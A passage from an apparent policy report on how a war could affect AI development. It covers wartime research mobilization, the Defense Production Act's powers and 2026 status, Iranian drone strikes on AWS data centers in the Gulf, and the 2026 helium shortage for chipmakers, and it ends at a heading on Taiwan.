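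MIT claimed in 1946 that five years of wartime work had advanced radar by 25 years. MIT was not a neutral judge of its own work, but the effects on patents point in the same direction. In *America, Jump-started* (2020), Gross and Sampat collected the records of 2,254 OSRD contracts and identified 3,137 patented inventions that the agency had funded. They divided the country into clusters, each a field of technology in one county, such as electronics in Middlesex County, Massachusetts, where MIT is located. They calculated the share of each cluster's patents filed between 1941 and 1948 that came from OSRD funding, then compared clusters with high and low shares from 1930 to 1970.

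Clusters with and without OSRD patents had grown at similar rates before the war. By 1970, those with the highest OSRD shares were producing 40 to 50 percent more patents a year than those with none. Clusters with twice the OSRD share were patenting 20 percent more by 1960 and 30 percent more by 1970. Firms and inventors that had done no work for OSRD produced much of the growth, which did not depend on continued federal money. Gross and Sampat think the wartime laboratories attracted companies and skilled people, who then attracted more.

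OSRD did not choose places at random, and Bush's committee had close ties to MIT. The similar trends before the war make it less likely that the favored clusters would have grown quickly anyway. Inventors might also have just moved from one county to another, with no gain for the country, so Gross and Sampat compared American patenting with patenting abroad. By 1970, patenting in the quarter of technologies with the most OSRD support had grown over 50 percent more in the United States than in foreign countries. Wartime damage in Europe may explain some of that difference, but the comparison also uses fields that OSRD hardly touched, which should remove the effect of any damage that hit all fields equally.

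The growth took a long time to arrive. In Middlesex County, patenting in communications rose nearly 30-fold during the war, fell back almost to its old level, and did not grow rapidly again until the 1950s. A crash program for AI could also leave behind a stronger industry, but most of that benefit would come too late to affect a war or a forecast for the next five years.

### Cut off from foreign research

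War can also make scientists less productive, even when nobody drafts them or bombs their laboratories. The First World War split the scientific world into an Allied camp, which included Britain, France and later the United States, and a Central camp around Germany and Austria-Hungary. Journals arrived late or not at all, and organizers canceled international conferences. After the war, Allied scientists boycotted their German and Austrian colleagues, so the split lasted well into the 1920s.

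*Frontier Knowledge and Scientific Production* (Iaria, Schwarz and Waldinger, 2018) measured how the First World War affected citations between enemy camps, using lists of the world's university scientists in 1900 and 1914 and every paper in 160 leading journals from 1900 to 1930. The share of citations that went to recent research from the enemy camp fell by about 85 percent relative to research from home. Citations to the enemy's prewar work did not fall in the same way, so scientists were probably still willing to cite the enemy but had not seen the new papers.

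To measure how much this hurt research, they compared fields within countries. American biochemists had relied heavily on leading research from the other camp, while American biologists relied more on research from home. After 1914 the biochemists' output of papers fell by about 30 percent relative to the biologists'. Scientists who had relied on the other camp's research also produced less work that earned Nobel nominations and fewer new terms that later appeared in patents. The result held when the three economists left out chemists, many of whom worked on poison gas, and when they allowed for wartime conditions that differed by camp and field.

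Most of the damage came from losing access to a small amount of very good research. Scientists who had depended on the top 1 percent of papers lost at least twice as much output as those who had depended on the top 3 percent, and the most productive scientists lost the most in absolute terms. A government would probably classify AI research of this quality. Chinese and American researchers can download each other's papers within hours, so blocking the mail would not separate them today, but classification would, and it would also separate American laboratories from one another. The estimate from 1914 doesn't carry over directly to AI, because frontier companies already keep many of their methods secret and so have less openness to lose.

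### How fast AI researchers could change tasks

A government that wanted today's AI researchers could leave them at their companies and pay for particular work, as OSRD did, or bring them into a classified project, as Groves did. The first approach is much faster because the researchers already have the software and chips they need, and a letter of intent could start them within days. One to three months seems a reasonable estimate after including time to agree on a task and move computing work around. That is close to the two months the MIT laboratory took from its start to its first tests.

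A project would have to clear people before they could start classified work. A new top-secret clearance usually takes many months, though officials can grant interim access sooner. The United States also reserves clearances for its citizens, with narrow exceptions, and many AI researchers come from abroad, a large number of them from China. Those who have become citizens can apply, but having close relatives in China can make the investigation slower and its outcome less certain.

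Frontier companies do not publish counts of their researchers by citizenship, so the figures here are based on assumptions. Suppose that of 1,000 researchers at American companies, 500 are American citizens, 200 are Chinese citizens and 300 come from other countries. Suppose also that 80 percent of each group would agree to the work and that 90 percent of those who need a clearance would get one.

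| How the state organizes the work | Researchers available out of 1,000 | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Contracts, with staff staying at their companies | 800 | 1–3 months |
| Classified project, American citizens only | 360 | 2–12 months |
| Classified project, also open to non-Chinese foreigners | 576 | 2–12 months, plus time to change the rules |

If the frontier companies together employ 5,000 to 10,000 such researchers, which is a guess, a citizens-only project would get 1,800 to 3,600 people, or about half to nearly all of the MIT radar laboratory's peak staff. The result depends most on the researchers' willingness. If only half agreed, the citizens-only figure would drop from 360 to 225 per thousand. Raising the citizens' share of the workforce from 50 to 70 percent would instead increase the figure from 360 to 504.

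A state can in some ways order more than it could in 1940. It can classify research, bar foreign staff from sensitive technology under export rules, and make a company put government contracts first. It has much less power over the researchers. The Defense Production Act, the main American law for steering industry in an emergency, exempts employment contracts from its priority orders. The draft ended in 1973, and Congress would have to pass a law to bring it back. Even then, the experience of the 1940s suggests that drafting AI researchers would waste their skills. A researcher who wants no part in a project can resign, and one who stays reluctantly can do mediocre work that few outsiders would detect.

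Consent to war work was easier to get in 1942 than it would be today. Most leading physicists worked at universities, on modest salaries and with little research money, and few employers could offer them anything better than a war laboratory. Over 10 million Americans went into the armed forces, so nearly every scientist had friends or family at risk. James Conant, the president of Harvard and one of Bush's deputies, wrote that "human beings outdo themselves when their friends and relatives are facing battle". A blockade of Taiwan might not motivate AI researchers in the same way. Frontier AI companies also pay far more than a government would, partly in shares, and would lose a lot of money by lending out their best people at cost. Some Chinese-born researchers would not want to work against the country where their parents live.

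AI researchers would also be easier to mobilize than physicists were. Bush had to find his physicists at dozens of campuses and build laboratories for them. Investors have already gathered AI researchers into a few well-equipped companies, so the government could reach most of them with a handful of contracts. But a wartime program would therefore have less to add. OSRD multiplied federal research spending by ten or more and moved people from teaching or studying cosmic rays to working on radar. Frontier AI already has the money and the people, and a war would not train new researchers in a year or two. AI agents might fill some of the gap, provided there were chips to run them.

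The effect on AI progress would depend as much on what researchers were assigned to do as on how many were moved. OSRD put applied work ahead of basic science because its leaders wanted things that would help win the current war. They gave the atomic bomb priority over advanced rockets partly because they expected rockets to matter only in the next war. A government in a hurry might ask AI researchers for hacking tools, drone software and intelligence analysis that it could use within months. That would delay the next general model, because the people who would otherwise have trained it would be busy.

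## The Defense Production Act, from Korea to 2026

A president who wanted to redirect AI chips, power equipment or chipmaking machines during a war would probably start with the Defense Production Act. Congress passed it in September 1950, eleven weeks after North Korea invaded the South. Congress let four of its seven titles, or parts, lapse in 1953, according to Taxpayers for Common Sense, a budget watchdog. Those four had allowed the government to requisition property, cap prices and wages, settle labor disputes, and control consumer and real estate loans. The remaining titles, I, III and VII, give the president a lot of power over orders for goods but much less over property or people.

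### What the three titles allow

Title I covers priority orders and allocation. The government uses priority orders to make suppliers fill its orders before anyone else's. Contracting officers rate these orders DX for the few programs that the Defense Department ranks highest and DO for the rest. DX orders go ahead of DO orders, and both go ahead of unrated ones. Suppliers must put the same rating on their own orders for parts, so the priority passes down the supply chain. The Pentagon places about 300,000 rated orders a year, mostly for routine purchases.

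Allocation goes further by letting the president decide who receives a scarce material, service or facility, and on what terms. To ration a material across the civilian market, the president must find that it is scarce and essential to defense, and that the government could not otherwise meet defense needs without badly disrupting normal supply (Congressional Research Service, *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026*, 2026). Presidents have barely used this broadly worded power since the Korean War, according to the former military appeals judge James Baker, whom Rozenshtein cites in *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can't Do to Anthropic* (2026).

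Title III lets the government pay for new capacity. It can lend to a company, guarantee a bank's loan, subsidize a plant or promise to buy what the plant will make. Purchases and subsidies worth more than $50 million for any one shortfall need an act of Congress, though a president can waive some of the title's requirements in a national emergency. Congress has provided at least $13.1 billion under the Act since fiscal year 2020, including $10 billion for the pandemic. That $13.1 billion would pay for about one very large AI data center. The Defense Department has asked for $30.4 billion for fiscal year 2027, including $5.6 billion for missiles and munitions.

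Title VII, which contains the Act's definitions, also lets the government require companies to hand over information about their industry. The government can sponsor voluntary agreements too, which let competitors coordinate production and give them a defense against antitrust suits. Such agreements first require the president to find that conditions "may pose a direct threat to the national defense". Donald Trump made that finding in a memorandum of 11 June 2026. The Jerusalem Post's *Donald Trump invokes defense production act, citing limited capacity, supply chains* links the memorandum to munitions. In a war over Taiwan, chip designers and cloud companies could use such an agreement to share out the remaining memory and packaging.

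### What a company may refuse

A supplier must normally accept a rated order, but the Commerce Department's rules allow exceptions. It may refuse if the buyer won't meet its usual terms of sale or payment, or if the order is for something it doesn't supply. It may also refuse to sell a product that it makes only for its own use and hasn't sold in the past two years. If it can't deliver by the requested date, it must offer the earliest date it can meet.

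Companies have little time to answer a rated order. In December 2026 the Interior Department issued rules for rated energy orders, which it adapted from the Energy Department's. According to Headwaters Wire's *Interior issues interim rule setting Defense Production Act energy priority procedures* (2026), a company generally has 15 working days to accept or reject a DO order and 10 for a DX order. Some emergency orders need an answer within two days.

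Willful refusal is a crime punishable by a fine of up to $10,000, up to a year in prison, or both. The fine would be trivial for a chip company, but the prison term might matter to its executives. The government can also ask a court to order compliance. If a company obeys, customers whose orders it delays as a result can't sue it for damages.

Nvidia sells chips to many buyers, so it would have few grounds to refuse a rated order for them. A company that built a data center only for its own models could claim the own-use exception, although the claim would be weaker if it had rented out space, as xAI has done in Memphis. The government could still use allocation, which covers services and facilities as well as goods.

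The law is least clear on whether the government can compel a company to make a product it has never offered. Rozenshtein, writing after the Pentagon threatened to use the Act against the AI company Anthropic in February 2026, notes that some federal agencies think it can. Baker replies that Congress would have said so clearly if it had meant to grant that power. An order for more of an existing chip therefore has a much stronger legal basis than an order to design a new one.

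### Korea, ventilators and vaccines

During the Korean War the government used Title I to ration steel, copper and aluminum. It revived the Controlled Materials Plan from the Second World War, which gave each agency a fixed share of the metal. The plan took effect in July 1951, ten months after the Act passed, even though officials already had a working design. Federal loans and purchase commitments helped double American aluminum capacity, but that took several years.

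Results came much faster during the pandemic. On 27 March 2020 Trump ordered the health secretary to use the Act to make General Motors accept a ventilator contract and give it priority over other orders. An Indiana plant shipped the first machines three weeks later, and the company delivered all 30,000 in about five months. The order probably contributed little to this speed, because General Motors had started work a week earlier with Ventec, a small firm that had a finished ventilator design but needed a bigger factory.

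Vaccine makers received priority ratings that put them ahead of other drug companies for supplies and factory time. Moderna signed its federal supply contract in August 2020, shipped its first doses in December, and had delivered 100 million by the end of March 2021. But Catalent, a contractor that fills vials for many drug companies, had to put vaccines first, which left Horizon Therapeutics short of a drug for patients with thyroid eye disease for several months.

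### AI reports and power lines

In October 2023 President Joe Biden issued an executive order that used Title VII to make AI developers report on their largest training runs, their safety test results, and their ownership and protection of model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. The requirement applied to models trained with more than 10^26 operations, and companies had 90 days to start reporting. Republicans called the order overreach, and Trump rescinded it in January 2025.

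A wartime government would need similar reports before it could allocate chips. Chips should be easier to track than steel was in 1942, because a few companies own most of them, but the government would still have to ask how each cluster was being used and whether its owner could spare it. The 2023 order suggests that a first survey would take about three months, or less if officials asked only the five largest owners.

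In 2026 the administration turned to Title III to fund energy projects. Congress had set aside $1 billion for the Act in July 2025, and in April 2026 Trump issued findings that made several kinds of energy project eligible. Roll Call's *Defense Production Act funds steered to GOP-backed energy projects* (2026) lists up to $425 million to upgrade 13 coal plants, up to $75 million for a coal export terminal in California, and $42 million for a gas pipeline from Pennsylvania to New York. The Department of Energy's *Energy Department to Use Defense Production Act Funding to Restart American Refinery* (2026) adds up to $150 million for oil refineries.

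The grid project in Virginia and West Virginia is the most relevant of these to AI. In October 2026 the Energy Department offered up to $50 million for the two-year project, which should add about 290 megawatts of transmission capacity. If all of that went to AI, it could supply about 145,000 chips, assuming each chip needs about 2 kilowatts including cooling and other equipment. But the utility, Appalachian Power, also serves homes and factories, and the new capacity would arrive about two and a half years after the president's finding.

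| Use of the Act | Title | Time to a result |
|---|---|---|
| Metal rationing, 1950–51 | I | 10 months from the law to the start of rationing |
| Ventilators, 2020 | I | 3 weeks to the first machines, 5 months to all 30,000 |
| Moderna vaccine, 2020–21 | I | 4 months from contract to first doses, 7–8 months to 100 million |
| AI reporting, 2023–24 | VII | 90 days to the first reports |
| Virginia and West Virginia grid, 2026 | III | 6 months to the award, then 2 years to build |

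Results came quickly when someone already had a product or a working plant. The grid project has money and political support, but workers still have to rebuild the lines.

### The law in December 2026

As of early December 2026, the Act is in force but due to expire on 11 December. Congress has always given most of the Act an end date and has repeatedly renewed it for short periods. The 2018 renewal ran out on 30 September 2025, and the Act lapsed until November. In December 2025, Congress moved the next expiry date from 30 January 2026 to 30 September 2026, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* (2026).

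Congress next extended the Act by ten weeks in a stopgap spending bill. Section 2004 of the Senate Appropriations Committee's *Division B—Authorizing Extensions* (2026) moves the Act's expiry date to 11 December. The Senate passed the bill by 90 votes to 6 on 8 August, and the House passed it by 370 to 48 on 1 September. The president signed it the next day, according to GovConWire's *New CR Blocks New Defense Production Starts*. The same law bars the Defense Department from using its funds to start new production or to exceed 2026 production rates, so for now a rated order may get priority but no funding.

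In April 2026 the House Financial Services Committee voted 41 to 0 for a bill that would renew the Act for longer, to September 2031, but by mid-August nobody had introduced a matching bill in the Senate. In June Representative Gary Palmer proposed amending the annual defense bill to include a plain extension to the same date (House Rules Committee, *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–33*, 2026).

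A lapse in the Act does limited damage. According to the law firm Haynes Boone, agencies can't sign new rated contracts or add ratings to old ones during a lapse, but existing rated contracts continue, and agencies can arguably place new orders under them. The Act also lapsed from October 1990 to August 1991, so the United States fought the whole 1991 Gulf War without it. President George H. W. Bush used older statutes to give military orders priority. In a great-power war, Congress would almost certainly renew the Act within days. Short renewals do more harm to Title III, because a company deciding whether to build a plant wants to know the government's program will outlast construction.

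### What it could speed up in a war

The Act could help most with data centers that have chips and workers but lack electrical equipment. Buyers of large transformers and gas turbines often wait years, largely because other customers ordered first. If a plant has orders for 300 large transformers and can make only 100 a year, with or without government ratings, a new buyer waits about three years. If the government rates an order for ten, the plant can start on them at once, and every other customer waits about five weeks longer. If it rates orders for 100, the others wait a year longer, and if it rates all 300, nobody gains.

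So priority orders could help a few urgent sites a great deal. A site that takes 12 months to build but would wait 36 months for a turbine might open two years sooner.

| What AI needs | What a priority order could do | What it could not do |
|---|---|---|
| Gas turbines | Put a data center ahead of power companies at plants in the United States | Increase the number of turbines those plants can make |
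| Transformers | Do the same at American factories | Compel the foreign factories that make most large transformers |
| AI chips | Send Nvidia's deliveries to chosen users | Make the Taiwanese fabs ship through a blockade |
| High-bandwidth memory | Claim what Micron makes in the United States | Compel SK Hynix or Samsung in South Korea |
| Chipmaking tools | Put an American fab first in line at American toolmakers | Compel ASML in the Netherlands |
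| Skilled workers | Very little, since the Act exempts employment contracts | Train an electrician or a process engineer in a few months |

The United States has agreements with several allies, including the Netherlands and Japan, under which it can ask for priority on defense orders. Companies there mostly take part voluntarily. In a war over Taiwan those governments might also want the machines for themselves.

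The Act would save much less time on a new fab, because much of the wait is for ASML's machines and construction. If American equipment were causing the delay and priority orders saved six months on it, a project of four to five years would still take about four. Title III could pay for the fab, but it would need far more money than Congress has usually given it.

All this makes the Act more useful before a war than during one. Extra transformer factories and packaging lines take years to build, so a president would have to order them years before they are needed. Title I does not require a declared war or emergency.

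### Other powers and the steel seizure case

The Federal Power Act lets the energy secretary order power plants to run and utilities to connect their grids during a war or an emergency. If an order conflicts with environmental law, it lasts at most 90 days, but the secretary can renew it. The Trump administration used this power in 2025 to keep aging coal plants open. In a war, the secretary could use it to direct electricity to data centers within days, though homes or factories might lose power.

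Export control law lets the president stop American companies from sending chips abroad, which could free some for use at home. The International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977 allows the president to block foreign transactions and freeze foreign property after declaring an emergency over a threat from abroad. Courts limit these powers. Early in 2026 the Supreme Court struck down most of Trump's emergency tariffs, partly because judges distrust claims of vast power that rest on vague wording.

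Presidents have also tried to take over plants. In April 1952, during the Korean War, steelworkers were about to strike, so President Harry Truman told his commerce secretary, Charles Sawyer, to seize most of the country's steel mills and keep them running. Truman argued that a strike would endanger soldiers and that the Constitution gave him the power to prevent one, but the companies sued.

On 2 June the Supreme Court ruled against Truman by six votes to three, in *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer*. Justice Hugo Black wrote that a president's power must come from an act of Congress or from the Constitution, and that neither had authorized the seizure. Courts now rely more on the separate opinion of Justice Robert Jackson, who argued that a president has the most power when Congress has approved an action, less when it has been silent, and least when it has refused. Congress had refused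 in this case, since in 1947 it had considered a power to seize plants in labor disputes and left it out. Truman returned the mills, and the workers struck for more than seven weeks.

The ruling limits what a president could do with data centers. Congress let the Act's requisition power lapse in 1953, so a president who took over an AI company and cited only the war as justification would be in roughly Truman's position. One older route remains under the Selective Service Act of 1948, which lets the president place an order for the armed forces and take over a plant whose owner refuses to fill it. That law covers goods that Congress has authorized exclusively for the military or for nuclear weapons work, so it would apply far more readily to an order for chips in a military computer than to the seizure of a commercial AI lab. Congress could also pass a broader law, and it gave Roosevelt sweeping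 war powers eleven days after Pearl Harbor.

### Has "national defense" become too broad?

Supporters value the Act because it already exists. Agencies have the forms, suppliers know the ratings, and a president could send the first orders on the day a war began. Baker, the judge whom Rozenshtein cites, observes that officials can often get what they want through consultation, without invoking the Act, because the company knows they could invoke it. Donald Nelson had found the same with his powers at the War Production Board.

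Critics think presidents have turned a war law into a source of money for favored industries. In *The Defense Production Act*, an essay for the libertarian Cato Institute, Grabow (2026) calls the law "a general-purpose tool of presidential economic intervention" and blames both parties. Roll Call's reporters note that the administration announced several of the 2026 energy projects in places with close election races, and that officials often justified them by promising lower energy costs. Experts doubted that the money for refineries would lower fuel prices much, according to CBS News' *Trump to use the Defense Production Act to boost U.S. gas*.

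Much of the Act's expansion came from Congress itself. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Evaluating the Defense Production Act*, lawmakers broadened the definition of national defense over the years and named energy as strategic and critical. The Act's text also covers renewable energy, as Farber (2026) points out in *Would You Believe That, by Law, Renewables are a National Defense Priority?* A Democratic president funding clean energy and a Republican president funding coal can therefore both find support in the statute.

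In a war over Taiwan, the definition would easily cover chips for military AI. Chips for a company's next general model are a harder case, and coverage might depend on whether the armed forces planned to use the model. The critics are right that the Act has become a convenient source of money, but the broad definition also lets a president prepare before a war starts. The House bill would limit priority orders to declared national emergencies, natural disasters and public health emergencies. That may not restrain presidents much, since they can declare a national emergency themselves. The Interior Department cited an existing energy emergency when it issued its December rules without first asking for public comment.

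## The 2026 Gulf war: data centers hit and helium cut off

The Defense Production Act is useful only while data centers keep running and materials keep reaching the chip plants. In 2026 Iran interrupted both in the Persian Gulf. The United States and Israel began bombing Iran in late February, and Iran fired missiles and drones at Gulf states that host American troops. It also closed the Strait of Hormuz, the only sea route out of the Gulf. The strait was still shut in late August, according to Fortune's *Six months into the Iran war, Hormuz is still shut* (2026).

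### The strikes on Amazon's data centers

On 1 March 2026 Iranian drones hit two data centers in the United Arab Emirates run by Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business. Another drone landed near an AWS site in Bahrain and damaged it. The Uptime Institute, which certifies data centers, called this the first confirmed military attack on a major cloud provider, according to Tom's Hardware's *Iranian drone strikes hit three AWS data centers*.

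In its first notice, quoted by 404 Media, AWS described "objects that struck the data center, creating sparks and fire". Firefighters cut off the building's power and its backup generators. AWS later reported structural damage, loss of power and, at some sites, water damage from firefighting.

AWS divides each region into availability zones, which are separate data centers with their own power, cooling and network links. A customer with copies in two zones can keep working if one fails. The strikes knocked out two of the UAE region's three zones. The design protects well against accidents, which rarely hit two sites at once, but an attacker can aim at all three zones on the same day. If accidents gave each zone a 1 percent chance of failing in a given month, independently of the others, two or more would fail in about 3 months out of 10,000.

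Several of the UAE's largest banks reported disruptions, as did two payments firms and Careem, a ride-hailing and delivery app.

Iran's Revolutionary Guards said they had targeted the Bahrain site because AWS does computing work there for the US military. AWS declined to comment. *Iran's attacks on Amazon data centers in UAE, Bahrain* (Kahn, 2026) reports that the US military does use AWS for some work, including running Anthropic's model Claude for intelligence tasks. It is not known whether the strikes interrupted any of this work. Iran later threatened Nvidia and Microsoft, and in April it struck an Oracle data center, according to *Iranian missile blitz takes down AWS data centers in Bahrain and Dubai* (Morales). If military work makes a company's data centers targets, a government that mobilizes commercial AI in a larger war gives the enemy a reason to attack more of them.

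### More than six months without a repair date

AWS's repair estimates kept getting longer. It first expected to reconnect one damaged zone within hours. A day later it told customers that recovery would be "prolonged", according to Bloomberg Law's *Drone Strikes Damage Amazon Data Centers in the UAE and Bahrain* (2026). AWS then stopped billing customers in both regions and said repairs would take several months, according to The Times of Israel's *Amazon says Bahrain, UAE cloud regions damaged in Iran war*.

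| When | What AWS expected |
|---|---|
| 1 March | Several hours to reconnect the first zone |
| 2 March | A prolonged recovery |
| Spring | Several months to restore normal operations |
| 15 September | No date for restoring service, and no way to recover some of the data |

In September AWS gave up on recovering data that customers had stored only in Bahrain or only in one of the UAE zones. It had "exhausted every option" in Bahrain, according to Geo News' *Amazon says unable to reactivate UAE, Bahrain data centres* (2026). InfoQ's *AWS Cannot Restore Data Held Only in Damaged Middle East Availability Zones* (2026) explains that the damage there covered several zones and was more than AWS had designed its services to withstand. AWS was still trying to recover resources in the other two UAE zones, according to its notice on StatusGator's *Minor Amazon Web Services outage*.

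This is poor evidence of how long it takes to repair a data center after a single hit, because Iran kept attacking. In July it claimed to have destroyed Amazon's main site in Bahrain with cruise missiles, according to TechSpot's *Iran claims it destroyed Amazon's main data hub in Bahrain* (2026). Diplomats had arranged two pauses in the fighting by August, but neither led to a lasting agreement, according to Al-Monitor's *Another US-Iran truce, same Hormuz standoff* (2026). So although the heaviest fighting came in bursts, repair crews never had a long period when they could count on working safely.

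Companies have built entire AI data centers in less time than AWS's Bahrain region has been offline, so the danger of further attacks probably delayed AWS more than the repairs did. In a larger war, it seems reasonable to assume that a badly damaged site would stay out of use for as long as the enemy could easily hit it again, and for several months after that.

### Why a cheap weapon can disable a data center

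Data centers are large, hard to hide and impossible to move. They turn nearly all the electricity they use into heat, and much of the equipment that removes it stands on the roof or beside the building. If the cooling fails, operators have to shut down the servers within minutes, even if the servers are undamaged. Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, whom Kahn quotes, says an attacker can shut down a whole site by destroying only some of the cooling units. Backup generators are exposed too. Operators have traditionally relied on fences and guards to keep out spies and saboteurs, but these don't stop drones.

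Attacking a data center can cost far less than building one. Stargate UAE, the first part of a planned AI campus in Abu Dhabi, should cost $30 billion for 1 gigawatt of capacity, according to The Straits Times' *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* (2026). At that price, a 200-megawatt section costs about $6 billion. If an attack drone costs $50,000, a plausible figure for Iranian drones, and air defenses shoot down 99 out of every 100, each hit would cost the attacker $5 million, less than 0.1% of the cost of building the section. A hit would probably not destroy all the chips, but it could stop them from working for months.

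The strikes had little effect on Amazon as a whole. Most customers restarted their services in other regions from backups or from data they could still copy. AWS took in $42.2 billion in the second quarter of 2026, and its annualized revenue reached a record, according to Haranas (2026), *AWS 'Unable To Restore' Data Centers Hit By Iran Strikes*.

A frontier AI company that lost one of its largest sites would find it harder to recover. It could easily keep a copy of a half-trained model elsewhere, so it might lose little of the work already done. But to continue training at the same speed, it would need hundreds of thousands of unused AI chips, and few are available. A government could order other companies to give up their chips, but this would disrupt those companies' own work.

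The UAE and Bahrain are just across the Gulf from Iran, so the Gulf strikes are a good guide to what could happen to data centers in places such as Japan or South Korea in a war with China, which has far more long-range missiles than Iran. But most of the world's AI compute is in the United States, thousands of kilometers from any hostile great power, and the strikes are a poor guide to what would happen there. To attack data centers in Tennessee or Texas, an enemy would have to rely on sabotage, cyberattacks or its longest-range weapons.

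### The Gulf's AI campuses

Trump and the Emirati government announced the Abu Dhabi campus in 2025. G42, an AI company that the UAE's national security adviser controls, leads the project and planned to put 5 gigawatts of capacity on a single 26-square-kilometer site. In April 2026 Iran's armed forces released a video that named Stargate UAE as a possible target and showed a map of its supposed location. The site is near an air base that hosts American troops and that Iran has attacked during the war.

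The Emirati government is now likely to spread most of the campus across the country, according to Reuters sources cited in The Straits Times. Officials are considering putting some data centers underground, and those with the most sensitive data inside mountains. They are also looking at blast-resistant concrete, spare cooling and power equipment, drone interceptors and electronic jamming. G42 said work was going as planned but that it kept the details under review.

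Spreading out the sites would limit the damage from one hit, but it would also give air defenders more places to protect. It could make training harder, because chips working on the same model have to exchange results constantly, and long-distance links are slower than the wiring inside a single site. Reuters could not establish how much the changes would add to cost or construction time.

The war has not stopped the first phase of the UAE–US AI campus. *UAE–US AI Campus* (Nagraj, 2026) reports that builders have completed two buildings with 200 megawatts of capacity. That is enough for about 100,000 chips at 2 kilowatts each, including cooling. *Gulf data center projects push ahead despite the risks of war* (Al-Eqtisadiah, 2026, in Arabic) reports that Humain, a state-backed Saudi company, is trying to raise $2.5 billion and still plans to build more than 6 gigawatts of capacity.

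Finding customers may be harder. OpenAI was expected to take a fifth of the Abu Dhabi campus but had not signed a lease by September, according to Tom's Hardware's *AWS tells clients to abandon Middle East data centers*. OpenAI says it is making good progress on the infrastructure. Iran's attacks may have caused the delay, but so could a disagreement over price. So far, the war seems to have changed the design of the Gulf's AI projects more than their size.

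### Why chip plants need helium

Helium comes out of the ground mixed with natural gas. Qatar, one of the largest exporters of liquefied natural gas (LNG), separates the helium as it processes the gas. Qatar normally supplies about 30 percent of the world's helium and ships almost all of it through the Strait of Hormuz.

Chip plants use helium mainly to remove heat. Etching machines work in a near-vacuum, with hardly any air to cool the wafers, so they pass a thin layer of helium behind each one. Helium conducts heat better than any other gas except hydrogen, which burns, and it does not react with the wafer. It also cools the extreme ultraviolet lithography machines needed to make leading-edge chips, according to Zafar's *Intel CEO Lip-Bu Tan Warned Helium Could Choke AI Chips in June* (2026). Neon could replace helium for some of this cooling but might cost 10,000 times as much, the physicist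 Moses Chan said in Marketplace's *Can chip manufacturers find an alternative to helium?* (2026).

Helium is hard to stockpile. Suppliers ship it as a liquid at about minus 269 degrees Celsius, and it slowly boils even in a well-insulated tank. A shipping container can typically hold it for about six weeks before having to vent gas. Plants can store it longer as compressed gas, but that takes far more space. The United States had a large underground reserve but sold it in 2024.

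Taiwan was the most exposed of the major buyers. Its chipmakers got nearly 88 percent of their imported rare gases, the group that includes helium, from Qatar in 2025, up from 46 percent four years earlier. In July, Hsiao warned in *Taiwan's semiconductor sector enters 2026 helium crunch* (2026) that this dependence left the plants vulnerable. A few days later, China temporarily banned helium exports to protect its own users, which worsened the shortage elsewhere (Hsiao, *China's temporary helium export ban signals fears*, 2026).

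### The shortage that chipmakers mostly absorbed

Forecasts in the spring differed widely. On 31 March G. Dan Hutcheson of the research firm TechInsights predicted that the loss of Qatar's helium would hardly affect chip sales, calling it "most likely a nothing burger" (Hutcheson 2026, *The Iran War's Helium disconnect*). Morales, however, warned that supplies of helium and other materials could take months or even years to recover after the war ended. In June Intel's chief executive, Lip-Bu Tan, called helium an overlooked bottleneck for AI chips.

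He based this on nine earlier disasters in the chip industry, one of which destroyed half the world's capacity to make a packaging material. He compared chip sales in the twelve months after each one with a five-year moving average centered on each month. On average, sales were less than 1 percent above the moving average. Prices were about 1 percent higher, and the number of chips sold was about half a percent higher.

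One weakness of this method is that the average includes the years after the disaster. If sales fell by 10 percent and never recovered, the average would fall too, and the drop would at first look like only about 5 percent. A collapse would still have been obvious, so the record supports his view that chipmakers are good at finding replacements.

The prediction has held up so far. In November, eight months after the strait closed, the chemist Sophia Hayes told Marketplace that she had not heard of any chip company shutting down a plant. Early in the war, the memory maker SK Hynix said it had a range of suppliers and enough stock. Polar Semiconductor, a smaller firm in Minnesota, reported that one of its three suppliers was limiting deliveries.

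No shutdowns have been reported, but output could still have fallen slightly. Epoch AI estimated in October that sales of AI computing power were still growing 2.5-fold a year, but its data end in mid-2026. Leading-edge chips take several months to make, so most of those sold by then had entered the fab before the shortage began. Sales for the whole year will be a better test, though strong demand for AI could raise them even if the shortage slightly reduced chip output.

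Stocks alone could not have kept the plants running for eight months, so chipmakers must have found helium elsewhere or used less of it. Customs data show that they found other suppliers. By July, Taiwan, South Korea and Japan were buying more of their helium and similar gases from the United States than from any other country (Wang, 2026, *US becomes top helium source for Taiwan, South Korea and Japan*).

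Chipmakers could also outbid other users. Helium is a tiny part of the cost of a chip, so they can pay several times the usual price with little effect on their total spending. Suppose they normally use 25 of every 100 units of helium. Losing Qatar's 30 units leaves 70, so chipmakers can still have all they need if other users, such as hospitals, laboratories and party shops, cut their use by 40 percent, from 75 units to 45. Long-term contracts limit how much chipmakers can gain by outbidding others, since a supplier that runs short may cut deliveries to all its customers.

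Qatar's gas exports recovered slowly. Tracking data showed no Qatari LNG tankers passing through the strait in August, though some may have crossed with their transponders off, and traffic picked up in September, according to MarineLink's *Qatar-Linked LNG Tankers Resume Hormuz Transits* (2026). By November, loadings had reached about half their prewar level, as gCaptain's *Qatar LNG Loadings Pick Up to Around Half of Pre-War Levels* (2026) reports. Helium exports may recover along with the gas, but in November Marketplace still described Qatar's share of the helium supply as cut off. The US Department of Energy had added helium to its list of critical materials in October.

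The helium shock could be absorbed because there were other producers to buy from and less essential users who could go without. A loss of high-bandwidth memory would be harder to absorb, because only three firms make it and AI chips already use almost all of it. The chip plants themselves were also not attacked in 2026.

A great-power war would also probably cut off many materials at once. If chipmakers had an independent 90 percent chance of replacing each of ten threatened materials in time, they would have only about a 35 percent chance of replacing all ten. The switch to American helium has also created a new risk, according to Wang's *Asian chipmakers' shift to US helium raises concentration risk* (2026). Taiwan now gets much of its helium from across the Pacific, and a Chinese blockade could stop those ships too.

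## A war over Taiwan and the supply of AI chips

Chipmakers got through the loss of Qatar's helium because other countries had helium to sell. If a war cut off Taiwan's chips, AI companies could not replace them in the same way, because other countries make only a small fraction of the world's AI chips.

### What Taiwan makes

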